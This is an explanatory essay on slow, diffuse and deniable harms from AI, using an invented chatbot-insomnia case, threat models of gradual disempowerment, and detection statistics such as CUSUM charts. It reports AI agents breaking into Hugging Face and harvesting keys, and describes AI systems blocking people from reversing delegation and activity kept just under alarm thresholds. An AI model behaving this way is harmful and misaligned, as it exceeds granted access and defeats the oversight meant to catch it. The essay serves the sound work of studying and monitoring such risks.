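# Slow, diffuse and deniable harms from AI, and whether they can be detected

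## What makes a harm slow, diffuse and deniable

Some harms from AI build up over months or years across a large population, and nobody can firmly tie any one person's misfortune to an AI system. They are harder to trace than harms that happen as a single event, with a date, a victim and a log file. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety researchers may overlook these slower harms if they focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents.

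The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is an example of a traceable harm. In July a group of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out many steps by themselves) got into the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents planted a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines, then collected access keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and rebuilt the timeline within hours. It closed the hole and told the police, though it did not yet know whose model was behind the attack. By 26 August OpenAI had published its own findings about what its models did, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The research institute METR put the number of attacking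 agents at roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). On 16 November, four months after the disclosure, California sued OpenAI, which objected that the suit appeared to single it out, as Stanciuc wrote in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

In a hypothetical case, a popular chatbot keeps some of its users talking late into the night, and over a year slightly more of them develop chronic insomnia than otherwise would have. None of the chatbot's replies breaks a rule. A user who sleeps badly can blame a new job or a new baby, and the doctor has no reason to ask about chatbots. The harm goes unreported because no one knows the chatbot is contributing to it.

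### Three separate properties

A harm is slow if it builds up over months or years, with no single moment when it happens. It is diffuse if it falls on many people or many decisions and either affects each only a little or makes harm to each slightly more likely. It is deniable if nobody can show what caused any single case, so that whoever is responsible can credibly dispute it. The insomnia has all three properties, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur alone.

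A harm can be slow, diffuse or deniable without being the other two. A payroll program that underpays one employee by twenty dollars a month for ten years causes a slow harm, but it has only one victim, and the payslips prove the underpayment. A billing fault that overcharges ten million customers by fifty cents in a single night causes a diffuse harm, but the company's own records show every wrong charge. A harm is only deniable if, for example, an AI tool for screening job applications rejects one qualified applicant on one afternoon, for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can reconstruct. The applicant may suspect bias, but the employer can answer that forty other people applied.

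Slowness and diffuseness are properties of the harm itself, but deniability depends on what evidence exists, so it can change while the harm stays the same. The applicant might have a case if the screening tool had kept a usable record of how it scored each application. The properties also reinforce each other. Over several years, people forget, companies delete records and other causes intervene. And when each victim loses very little, none has much reason to pay for an investigation.

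The literary scholar Rob Nixon named this pattern "slow violence". *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (Nixon, 2011) defines it as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", such as climate change, drifting toxins and the radioactive aftermath of wars. Nixon argued that people usually picture violence as an event, so the casualties of gradual violence go uncounted, which makes it harder to secure legal protection or redress. One of the book's examples is the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the 1940s and 1950s and where babies with fatal deformities were still being born in the 1980s. That harm was slow, but it fell on one small population and the tests were on record. On deniability, Nixon said in a Social Text interview that those who dump toxic electronic waste can "wash their hands" of the resulting deaths, because the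 deaths come late and the dumping does not look like violence.

Nixon was mainly concerned with how writers could make the public care about damage it could not see. With AI, it is often unclear whether the damage exists, so measurement has to come first. Related terms in writing on AI include accumulative risk (many smaller disruptions that add up and interact) and gradual disempowerment (the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation).

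### The invented case in numbers

Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users, and using it raises the share of them who develop chronic insomnia in a year from 5.0% to 5.1%. Both the case and the figures are invented.

Epidemiologists have standard terms for the parts of this comparison. Exposure is how much contact people have with the suspected cause. Here it could mean whether someone uses the chatbot, though hours of use after midnight would be a better measure. The baseline rate is how often the outcome occurs without the suspected cause, here 5.0% a year. The relative risk is the outcome's rate among the exposed divided by its rate among the unexposed.

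| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of new insomnia | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| New cases among 100 million users | 5,000,000 | 5,100,000 |

The chatbot causes 100,000 extra cases of insomnia a year, a relative risk of 5.1 / 5.0 = 1.02. Among the 5.1 million users who develop insomnia, about 1 in 51 does so because of the chatbot, and nothing distinguishes that person from the other 50. Even though the company caused 100,000 cases, it could answer every complaint by saying the insomnia would have happened anyway, and it would be right about 98% of the time.

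The baseline rate is the weak point in any such calculation because nobody can directly observe what would have happened to the same users without the chatbot. Researchers have to estimate it from non-users or from earlier years, but people who stay away from chatbots at night may sleep better for other reasons. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to ruin the result, because the effect disappears with a baseline of 5.1% and doubles with one of 4.9%.

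The same average can also result from very different patterns of harm. The 100,000 cases could come from a tiny added risk for every user, or from one million susceptible users whose rate jumps from 5% to 15% while everyone else's stays the same. The overall rate would be 5.1% either way. Within the susceptible group, however, the relative risk would be 3, and the chatbot would have caused two in every three cases. The harm would be much harder to deny once someone worked out who belonged to that group. Li and colleagues point out that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup, but caution that a badly designed search through subgroups produces unreliable findings. The net figure would also be the same if the chatbot caused insomnia in 300,000 people and prevented it in 200,000 others.

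### Where deniability comes from

The harm in the example is hard to detect partly because insomnia is already common. If the chatbot caused a disease that almost nobody otherwise gets, a handful of cases would be enough to raise suspicion. Insomnia, depression, debt and job loss happen all the time without AI, so a small increase in them is easy to miss.

A harm is also easier to deny when several causes act together. A user might have slept well despite either late conversations with a chatbot or a stressful job, but developed insomnia under both. Removing either one would then have prevented the insomnia, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it the chatbot caused. The direction of causation can also be unclear. Li and colleagues point out that when a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have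 turned to the assistant because of the isolation, or both. Even a full history of that user might not show which of these happened.

Even when nobody doubts that an AI system did harm, several parties may share responsibility. One firm trains a model, another uses it to build a companion app, an employer offers the app to its staff, and an employee chooses to stay up until three in the morning using it. Each can blame the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describes this division among model developers, application builders, deployers and users as a difficulty for liability law. It adds that outsiders struggle to trace harms to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

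Finally, someone usually gains by disputing the link. Nixon gives the example of the novelist Michael Crichton, who argued in 2004 that climate policy should wait for twenty more years of data. President George W. Bush received him in private and called him "an expert scientist", although the National Academy of Sciences had assured Bush that humans were warming the planet. Even a truthful call for more data can benefit someone by postponing a decision. In AI, the company best placed to measure a harm may have little reason to look for it. Bengio and colleagues note that private firms have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace". Others, including plaintiffs and competitors, gain by asserting a link, and their claims need the same scrutiny.

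Even if everyone involved were honest, the insomnia would be deniable because it is common and its causes are hard to separate. Split responsibility and an interest in keeping the harm in doubt arise from contracts, laws and profits, which governments can change, for instance by making companies disclose what they know. None of these features shows that a suspected harm is real, since an outsider may be unable to tell a true rise of 0.1 percentage points from no rise at all. Li and colleagues are right that difficulty of detection is no evidence that a risk is absent, but it doesn't support the claim that the risk exists either. Others can test a claim of slow harm only if it names the outcome, the people affected and the period.

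### How developers and governments look for harm

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's behaviour or abilities, which developers usually run before release. Testers write prompts or tasks, run the model on them, score the outputs against a fixed standard and compare the score with a threshold or with an earlier model's. They assume that the harm will show up in the outputs during the test and that somebody thought of it beforehand. Li and colleagues describe a case that fits these assumptions poorly, though they offer it as an illustration and do not claim to have observed it. A user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story. A tester who read any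 one of those answers would probably pass it.

Monitoring is the ongoing observation of a system in use, through logs, alarms or statistics. An operator picks a quantity, such as the error rate or the number of conversations that a filter flags, learns its normal level and sets a limit beyond which someone investigates. This works if the harm changes a quantity that the operator records and the operator knows its normal level. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using three workshops and 87 papers. It distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, from checks that a system still works as intended to measurement of its large-scale impacts. But it covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out societal indicators and economic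 trends. That limit matters for the insomnia because the chatbot company holds the conversations and clinics hold the diagnoses, so an alarm on either set of records alone would miss the connection.

Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed, or somebody misused it, in a potentially harmful way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, values it as a way to learn how AI does harm in practice, identify new risks and build the capacity to respond. The method suits the Hugging Face break-in very well. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, includes an automatically generated explanation that the case qualifies because news coverage explicitly named an AI agent as the cause of the breach, which directly did harm. Incident reporting thus depends on something happening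 at a particular time, and on somebody noticing it and connecting it with AI. A harm that accumulates may never meet those conditions. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues observe in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) that such a harm is unlikely to appear in databases that define an incident as a single event.

People can use each of these instruments for more than its usual purpose. A test could run for weeks, an operator could compare its logs with health records, and counting reports that mean little individually might reveal a pattern. It matters which of these could detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.1%, and how soon, because in the invented case every year of delay adds another 100,000 people who cannot sleep.

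## Threat models in which harm accumulates

An investigator needs to know what to look for before choosing an instrument. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a stated harm. In the insomnia example, a chatbot keeps people talking late, they sleep less, and some of them develop a chronic problem. Most published threat models for slow harm are far more sweeping, and several end in the collapse of civilisation. They are mostly offered as possibilities that deserve study, without probabilities. But each has at least one step that an investigator could in principle observe long before the final harm.

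### Competition and measurable targets

People who study AI risk often divide it into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, the culprit or the faulty machine. They proposed adding structural risk, in which a technology does harm by changing the incentives of the people around it. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a crisis into a war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. Replacing one person with a more careful one does little to reduce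 a structural risk.

Their AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake, and that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Competition thus put pressure on staff, which led to a thinner safety margin and then to a death. The death was traceable, and an inspector could have seen the disabled brake beforehand. An inspector could likewise detect any other safety check that a firm had dropped to keep up with rivals.

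In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Suppose a benefits office hands its decisions to an AI system and judges it by the number of cases it closes each week. Closed cases are easy to count, but it takes work to find out whether applicants received the money the law entitles them to. As the system gets better at closing cases, managers who see only the weekly count give it more work.

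*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a similar argument about GDP, which a highly polluting industrial policy might raise without improving anyone's wellbeing. People already pursue imperfect targets like this one, but AI could pursue them more effectively and on a larger scale, which would widen the gap between the target and the real goal. That gap is the observable step, but detecting it requires a separate measure of the real goal. The benefits office, for example, could have people re-examine a random sample of closed cases.

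### Disruptions that make the next one worse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources, causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. A disruption in one place spreads through connected systems and feedback amplifies it, until eventually the whole system passes a tipping point.

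Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

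The scenario depends on society already being fragile when the attack comes. An investigator could therefore look for declining resilience, for example by checking whether power grids, markets and public services now take longer to recover from shocks of similar size. One good year would be weak evidence against a decline, because Kasirzadeh expects partial recoveries even as conditions generally worsen.

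Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the 2010 Flash Crash as a precedent. Trading algorithms reacted to one large sell order and to each other, and in less than half an hour US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and then rebounded. Traders had taken years to automate the market to the point where this could happen. The crash supports the claim that a slow build-up can end in a sudden failure, but it is weaker support for the idea that nobody could trace the harm, since regulators identified the order that set it off.

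Bales calls his own version a polycrisis and breaks it into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will interact, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. The claim about interaction is the distinctive one. If H is the amount of harm, it says that for harms A and B

H(A and B together) > H(A alone) + H(B alone)

and that the difference is large. Bales's main reason is that some harms damage society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can feed unrest, which weakens governments. Responding to one harm uses up staff and money that another one needs, as Covid did in Britain's health system. Wealthy people can retreat to private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act may notice the least. Disinformation, meanwhile, makes it harder for people to agree that there is a problem at all. A researcher could test the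 inequality by comparing similar cyberattacks in places where another AI-related harm had and had not already taken hold.

### Losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well provided for. If AI replaces human participation, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system ever tries to take power.

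In the economy, firms that hand work to AI outcompete firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, households have less to spend, and production shifts away from what people want. Some of this could start early, because workers and employers have little reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over. In culture, AI supplies more of the art, argument and companionship that shape what people believe. In politics, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one that depends on their labour. Problems in one area spread to the others when, for example, companies spend growing profits on influencing policy and public opinion.

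The economic part of the model has the step that is easiest to observe. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70%. A long fall in both would fit the model. A comparable figure for the state would be the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Culture has no obvious equivalent, since a count of AI-generated songs or articles would not show who influenced whom.

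People could lose economic influence even while GDP and living standards rise. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Statistics would clearly show the harm once people could not afford food, but by then it would probably be too late to help.

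### Reliance that grows with use

The same worry applies to one person using one chatbot. Li and colleagues describe a loop in which a system observes what a user does, infers something about them, adapts what it presents, and observes the reaction. Social media already works this way, and Li and colleagues cite research in which people who received approval for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. A chatbot might strengthen this loop because it can compose a new answer for each user, whereas a feed mostly chooses among existing posts. Users also tell the chatbot why they rejected a suggestion, and it can remember the explanation in the next session. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and note that repetition can also help people learn.

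"Trajectory neglect" is the tendency to overlook harms that depend on a history of use. For example, an assessor might conclude that a system is safe for years of use because no sampled answer was unacceptable. Researchers can look for these harms by following the same users over time and checking for changes in an adverse outcome specified in advance.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns growing reliance into mathematics. Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows an AI advisor's advice. After each exchange it changes according to

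ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε(now) + η × (1 − ε(now))

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of η = 0.02 and δ = 0.005, a person who starts out following the advice 5% of the time would follow it just under 7% of the time after one exchange and about 74% after a hundred. In the long run the figure settles at η / (η + δ), or 80%.

A message can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what the person was already going to do, so checking how far each piece of advice changes behaviour would not reveal the problem. The length of the relationship also matters. In one of Oberman's examples, an advisor whose reward depends on the user's approval gains from cultivating reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. A limit on influence that a developer certified only at launch would not account for this difference.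 The model is deliberately crude. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, as well as changes in what people want.

### Who intends the harm

Most of these chains can occur without anyone intending harm. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, and in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, everyone can be responding sensibly to competition. Nobody is hiding these unintended harms, but no single organisation has the records that would reveal them.

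In other cases a firm profits from a harm and avoids investigating it. The chatbot company in the insomnia example might suspect that late-night use is bad for sleep and decide not to check. Such cases are hard to classify as either misuse or accident. One commenter on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads it as placing negligent but unintended harm between the two. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX, and that the term "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The distinction matters for evidence because a negligent firm may have written down its suspicions.

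A hostile actor may instead keep each act too small to provoke a response. Something close to this happens in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where criminals break into household devices and the break-ins look isolated until they form a pattern. Such an attacker is harder to monitor than a careless firm, because the attacker can learn what sets off an alarm and avoid it. An AI system could also make many small errors that each look like an ordinary mistake but all lean in one direction.

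Outcome statistics alone cannot distinguish a company that did not suspect harm from one that had decided not to find out. A rise in insomnia from 5.0% to 5.1% looks the same in both cases.

### Why nobody would correct it

Small harms add up to a large one only when whatever counteracts them is weak. Societies correct small harms all the time, so a model of accumulation has to explain why correction would fail. In Oberman's equation, for example, if reliance faded faster, with δ = 0.18 instead of 0.005, it would settle at 10% however long the person kept using the advisor.

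Competition is one reason the response to accumulating harm might be weak. Kulveit and colleagues argue that anyone who resists handing work to AI will eventually lose out to those who don't. This is convincing for a single firm, but a rule that binds all the firms in a market removes much of the disadvantage of resisting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that legislatures, agencies and courts often impose such rules within a country, but no equivalent authority exists between countries. They also mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Although the damage was slow, diffuse and international, governments signed the treaty in 1987, 13 years after scientists proposed that these chemicals might destroy ozone.

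Bales's argument that harms weaken the response to other harms is plausible, but he deliberately leaves out effects in the opposite direction. He acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation and that AI might make governments more capable, but sets these possibilities aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. Although this is a reasonable way to build a worst case and show how harms could compound, it doesn't establish that they would do so on balance.

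People may also notice harm too late. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Sensing can fail when indicators lag behind events or the data are too coarse. Of all the reasons, noticing too late applies most directly to harms such as the insomnia, and it requires neither superintelligence nor bad intentions. It is also the easiest to fix, since better measurement would help people notice sooner.

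Finally, correction may become impossible after a certain point. Christiano argued in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing course. This would explain why a late correction fails, but one of the other reasons would still have to explain why people would delegate that much in the first place.

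### Two objections to gradual scenarios

In August 2026 the philosopher Petr Jedlička objected, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues show societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In these scenarios, he argued, feedback loops only make matters worse, the public stays passive, and AI spreads in roughly the same way everywhere.

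People have resisted new technology before, which is a reason to expect something messier. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to win it back, a response known as reactance. Jedlička, however, expects other people to grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Governments also regulate AI differently. The European Union has stricter laws, China has its own binding rules, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures, so a single worldwide decline seems unlikely. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development,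 perhaps before the technology arrives.

Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios include little about organised resistance, but the claim that they contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh writes that society's capacity for self-correction diminishes as disruptions build up, which assumes that the capacity exists to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. The dispute is over whether correction weakens faster than the harms grow, and neither side has measured that.

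Some of Jedlička's examples also support the other side. Early decisions can lock in a technology, as a British law of 1846 did when it settled which railway gauge would prevail, and lock-in makes a bad arrangement harder to reverse. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

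Public resistance is also less reliable against harms that nobody can trace. A weaver could see the loom that threatened his wages, but a person with insomnia has no particular reason to suspect a chatbot. Jedlička observes that when companies lay people off, the political effect depends less on the true cause than on whom the public blames. If so, resistance might stop a harmful system, but it might just as easily stop a harmless one while the harmful one stays in use.

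The other objection is that society will have time to adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new species. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so they expect transformative effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of many jobs. Rapid improvement in AI models does not by itself refute this, because they think the economic effects arrive only when organisations use the improvements.

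Kulveit and colleagues could reply that their scenario doesn't depend on speed, since they argue that even incremental progress could leave people without influence. It might unfold over several decades of steady adoption. More time also helps only if people find out what is going wrong while they can still change it. Jedlička gives fossil fuels as an example of a technology whose risks became clear only once societies depended on it. The ozone treaty went better, and in that case scientists warned of a specific mechanism while governments could still replace the chemicals.

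Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's drawbacks to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and they name inequality, a slow and diffuse harm, as one of them. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether people will eventually lose control. They disagree less about what to do now, because Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, which requires more measurement.

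### What data could show

Evidence could count against each account, at least in principle, but few include a description of what that evidence would be. The table gives one such finding for each account, along with any measurable threshold the account includes.

| Account | Finding that would count against it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Firms under strong competition drop safety checks no more often than sheltered firms | None |
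| Measurable targets | Independent checks show the real goal improving along with the target | None |
| Accumulative risk | Recovery from similar shocks gets no slower as AI use grows | Left to later work |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI takes over much human work, yet people keep their share of income and political influence | Baselines of 60% and 70%, but no danger level |
| Polycrisis | Harms do no more damage together than separately | None |
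| Trajectory neglect | Short tests of outputs reliably predict how long-term users fare | None |
| Reliance on advice | People follow advice no more often after long use | Sixteen rounds, in an invented example |

Even these findings would seldom be conclusive. Labour's share of income could fall mainly because a few large companies gained market power, not because of AI. It could also hold steady for years because AI could not yet replace enough workers, and a supporter of the model could then say that the decline had not started. Kasirzadeh could make the same defence, having described the search for early-warning signals as an open question. When a critic objects that nobody could track so many small disruptions, Kasirzadeh replies that the model's complexity is an advantage because it encourages more targeted monitoring. That is a good argument for building monitors, but it does not establish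 which readings should cause alarm.

Oberman's exact threshold of sixteen rounds comes from an example with made-up values, so it cannot serve as a warning level for a real chatbot. Setting one would require researchers to estimate how fast reliance grows and fades in actual users. Kulveit and colleagues are closer to usable data, because statisticians already publish labour's share, along with job figures that might show displacement earlier. To turn the baseline into a prediction, Kulveit and colleagues would have to say how far the share should fall, by when, and how much work AI would be doing by then. A fall from 60% to 59% might be noise or the start of a long decline, and nobody can work out how many years of data it would take to tell without a predicted size for the fall.

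## How small an effect a monitor can detect

Researchers who have predicted the size of an effect can calculate how much data they would need to detect it. In the invented case where a chatbot raises the yearly rate of new insomnia from 5.0% to 5.1%, they would have to follow about 750,000 users and 750,000 comparable non-users for a year. An operator who monitors weekly figures would instead calculate how long such a small rise could last before it set off an alarm. Both calculations assume better data than anyone is likely to have.

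### Comparing two groups

Suppose researchers follow n users and n non-users for a year and count the new cases of insomnia. Even if the chatbot had no effect, the two rates would differ a little by chance. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are:

standard error = √( [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n )

Here p₀ is the rate among non-users and p₁ the rate among users. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, three times the effect the researchers are looking for.

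They also have to decide how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention they accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist. They also aim for 80% statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it does exist. The 5% limit means that they report an effect only when the difference they observe is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to clear that line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives the formula that Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, uses for two proportions:

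n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For insomnia, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0484) / 0.001², or about 750,000 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, because the formula squares the difference (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018, *Statistical primer*).

| Effect | Rates compared | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 5.0% and 5.05% | 3,000,000 |
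| The invented case | 5.0% and 5.1% | 750,000 |
| Ten times as large | 5.0% and 6.0% | 8,100 |
| Susceptible users only | 5.0% and 15.0% | 140 |

The last row assumes that all the harm falls on one million susceptible users, and that researchers can identify them and find similar non-users. A rough guess at who is susceptible would also help a lot. If all the susceptible people were among ten million who use the chatbot after midnight, the rate among those ten million would be 6%, and a study of late-night users would need only 8,100 people per group.

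A study that is too small can mislead. If the chatbot had the original effect, a study with 10,000 people per group would have about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference, barely more than the 5% chance if the chatbot were harmless. Nearly one in five of those significant results would wrongly suggest that the chatbot prevents insomnia. Even if the study found no difference, its 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) would extend 0.6 percentage points in either direction. Among 100 million users, a rise of that size would mean 600,000 extra cases a year.

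### Alarms over time

A health service that already keeps records would not have to recruit anyone. Suppose it covers 650,000 of the chatbot's users. At the baseline rate, about 625 of them would develop insomnia each week, with a standard deviation of about 25 from chance alone. The chatbot adds 2%, or 12.5 cases a week, which is a lasting shift of half a standard deviation.

The simplest alarm is a threshold. Staff investigate any week in which the count is above 700 or below 550, which is more than three standard deviations from the expected figure. Without the chatbot's effect, the count has a 0.27% chance of crossing one of those limits in a given week, which gives a false alarm every 370 weeks on average. With the effect, the chance rises to only 0.64%, and the average wait for an alarm is 155 weeks, or about three years. The threshold ignores earlier weeks, so even a long run of slightly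 high counts doesn't trigger an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up those small deviations. Staff first convert each week's count x into standard deviations from the expected figure, y = (x − 625) / 25. They then update a running total C:

C(now) = max(0, C(previous) + y − k)

They investigate when C exceeds a limit h. The standard settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Subtracting k each week stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and the floor at zero prevents a run of low weeks from masking a later rise. A second total, built the same way, is used to detect falls. If the first four weeks have 640, 650, 610 and 660 cases, the values of y are 0.6, 1.0, −0.6 and 1.4, and the values of C are 0.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.9.

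*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, includes a simulated example in which the average jumps by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh observation. None of the next eight observations crosses the three-standard-deviation threshold, but the cumulative sum (CUSUM) climbs from 0.14 to 5.91 by the fifth observation after the jump, which triggers an alarm. Statisticians later applied cumulative charts to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients for more than twenty years.

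The result of one simulation could be luck, so statisticians compare charts by the average number of periods before an alarm. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a post by the statistics software maker JMP, gives figures that match the textbook's and covers more sizes of shift.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Threshold | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
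| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM takes 38 weeks on average to detect the insomnia, compared with 155 for the threshold. Among all 100 million users, the chatbot would cause about 73,000 extra cases in 38 weeks and almost 300,000 in 155. The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. If staff lowered h to about 4.8, both charts would give a false alarm every 370 weeks, and the CUSUM would detect the insomnia in about 35 weeks on average. The threshold is faster only for shifts larger than about 2.5 standard deviations. A single week at five standard deviations above normal crosses the threshold immediately but adds only 4.5 to the CUSUM total.

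According to Bourazas's lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best value of k is half the shift one hopes to detect. The standard setting of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation. With a shift of half that size, y minus k averages zero, so the total reaches the limit only through random variation. Setting k to 0.25 and raising h to keep the same false-alarm rate would shorten the average wait to about 30 weeks.

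A monitor can also give false reassurance if it is set to look for too large an effect. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes this problem in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US project that links vaccinations to later diagnoses for more than nine million members of health plans. Its early method tested whether the data better fitted no added risk or a specific relative risk chosen by the investigators. If the true relative risk was 1.2 and they had chosen 2.0, the data would fit "no added risk" better, and the system would indicate no concern. By the same arithmetic, a monitor set to any relative risk above about 1.04 would tend to indicate no concern about the chatbot, whose relative risk is 1.02. The project switched to MaxSPRT, a method that tests for any relative risk above 1.

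Developers of AI monitors already use cumulative methods. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes CUSUM charts that track gradual changes in radiology images and Covid-19 audio data. *CENTRY* (2026) covers newer methods, including one that combines a small set of true labels with synthetic ones and limits the rate of false alarms. These methods could detect a shift in a system's inputs or error rate, but they would not detect the insomnia unless someone supplied data about sleep.

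### When the baseline moves

The chart needs less data than the two-group study partly because it treats the expected 625 cases as known. In practice staff would have to estimate that figure, and an estimate from a year of weekly counts would have a standard error of about 3.5 cases, more than a quarter of the 12.5 they are trying to detect. They would also have to estimate the standard deviation. If that estimate is too low, the limits will be too narrow and false alarms more frequent.

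The baseline can also change while the monitor is running. When Davis and colleagues tested their system on old records, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had led them to expect. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over those years, so recorded rates were higher when the newer vaccine was in use. The expected result appeared only after the researchers corrected for the trend.

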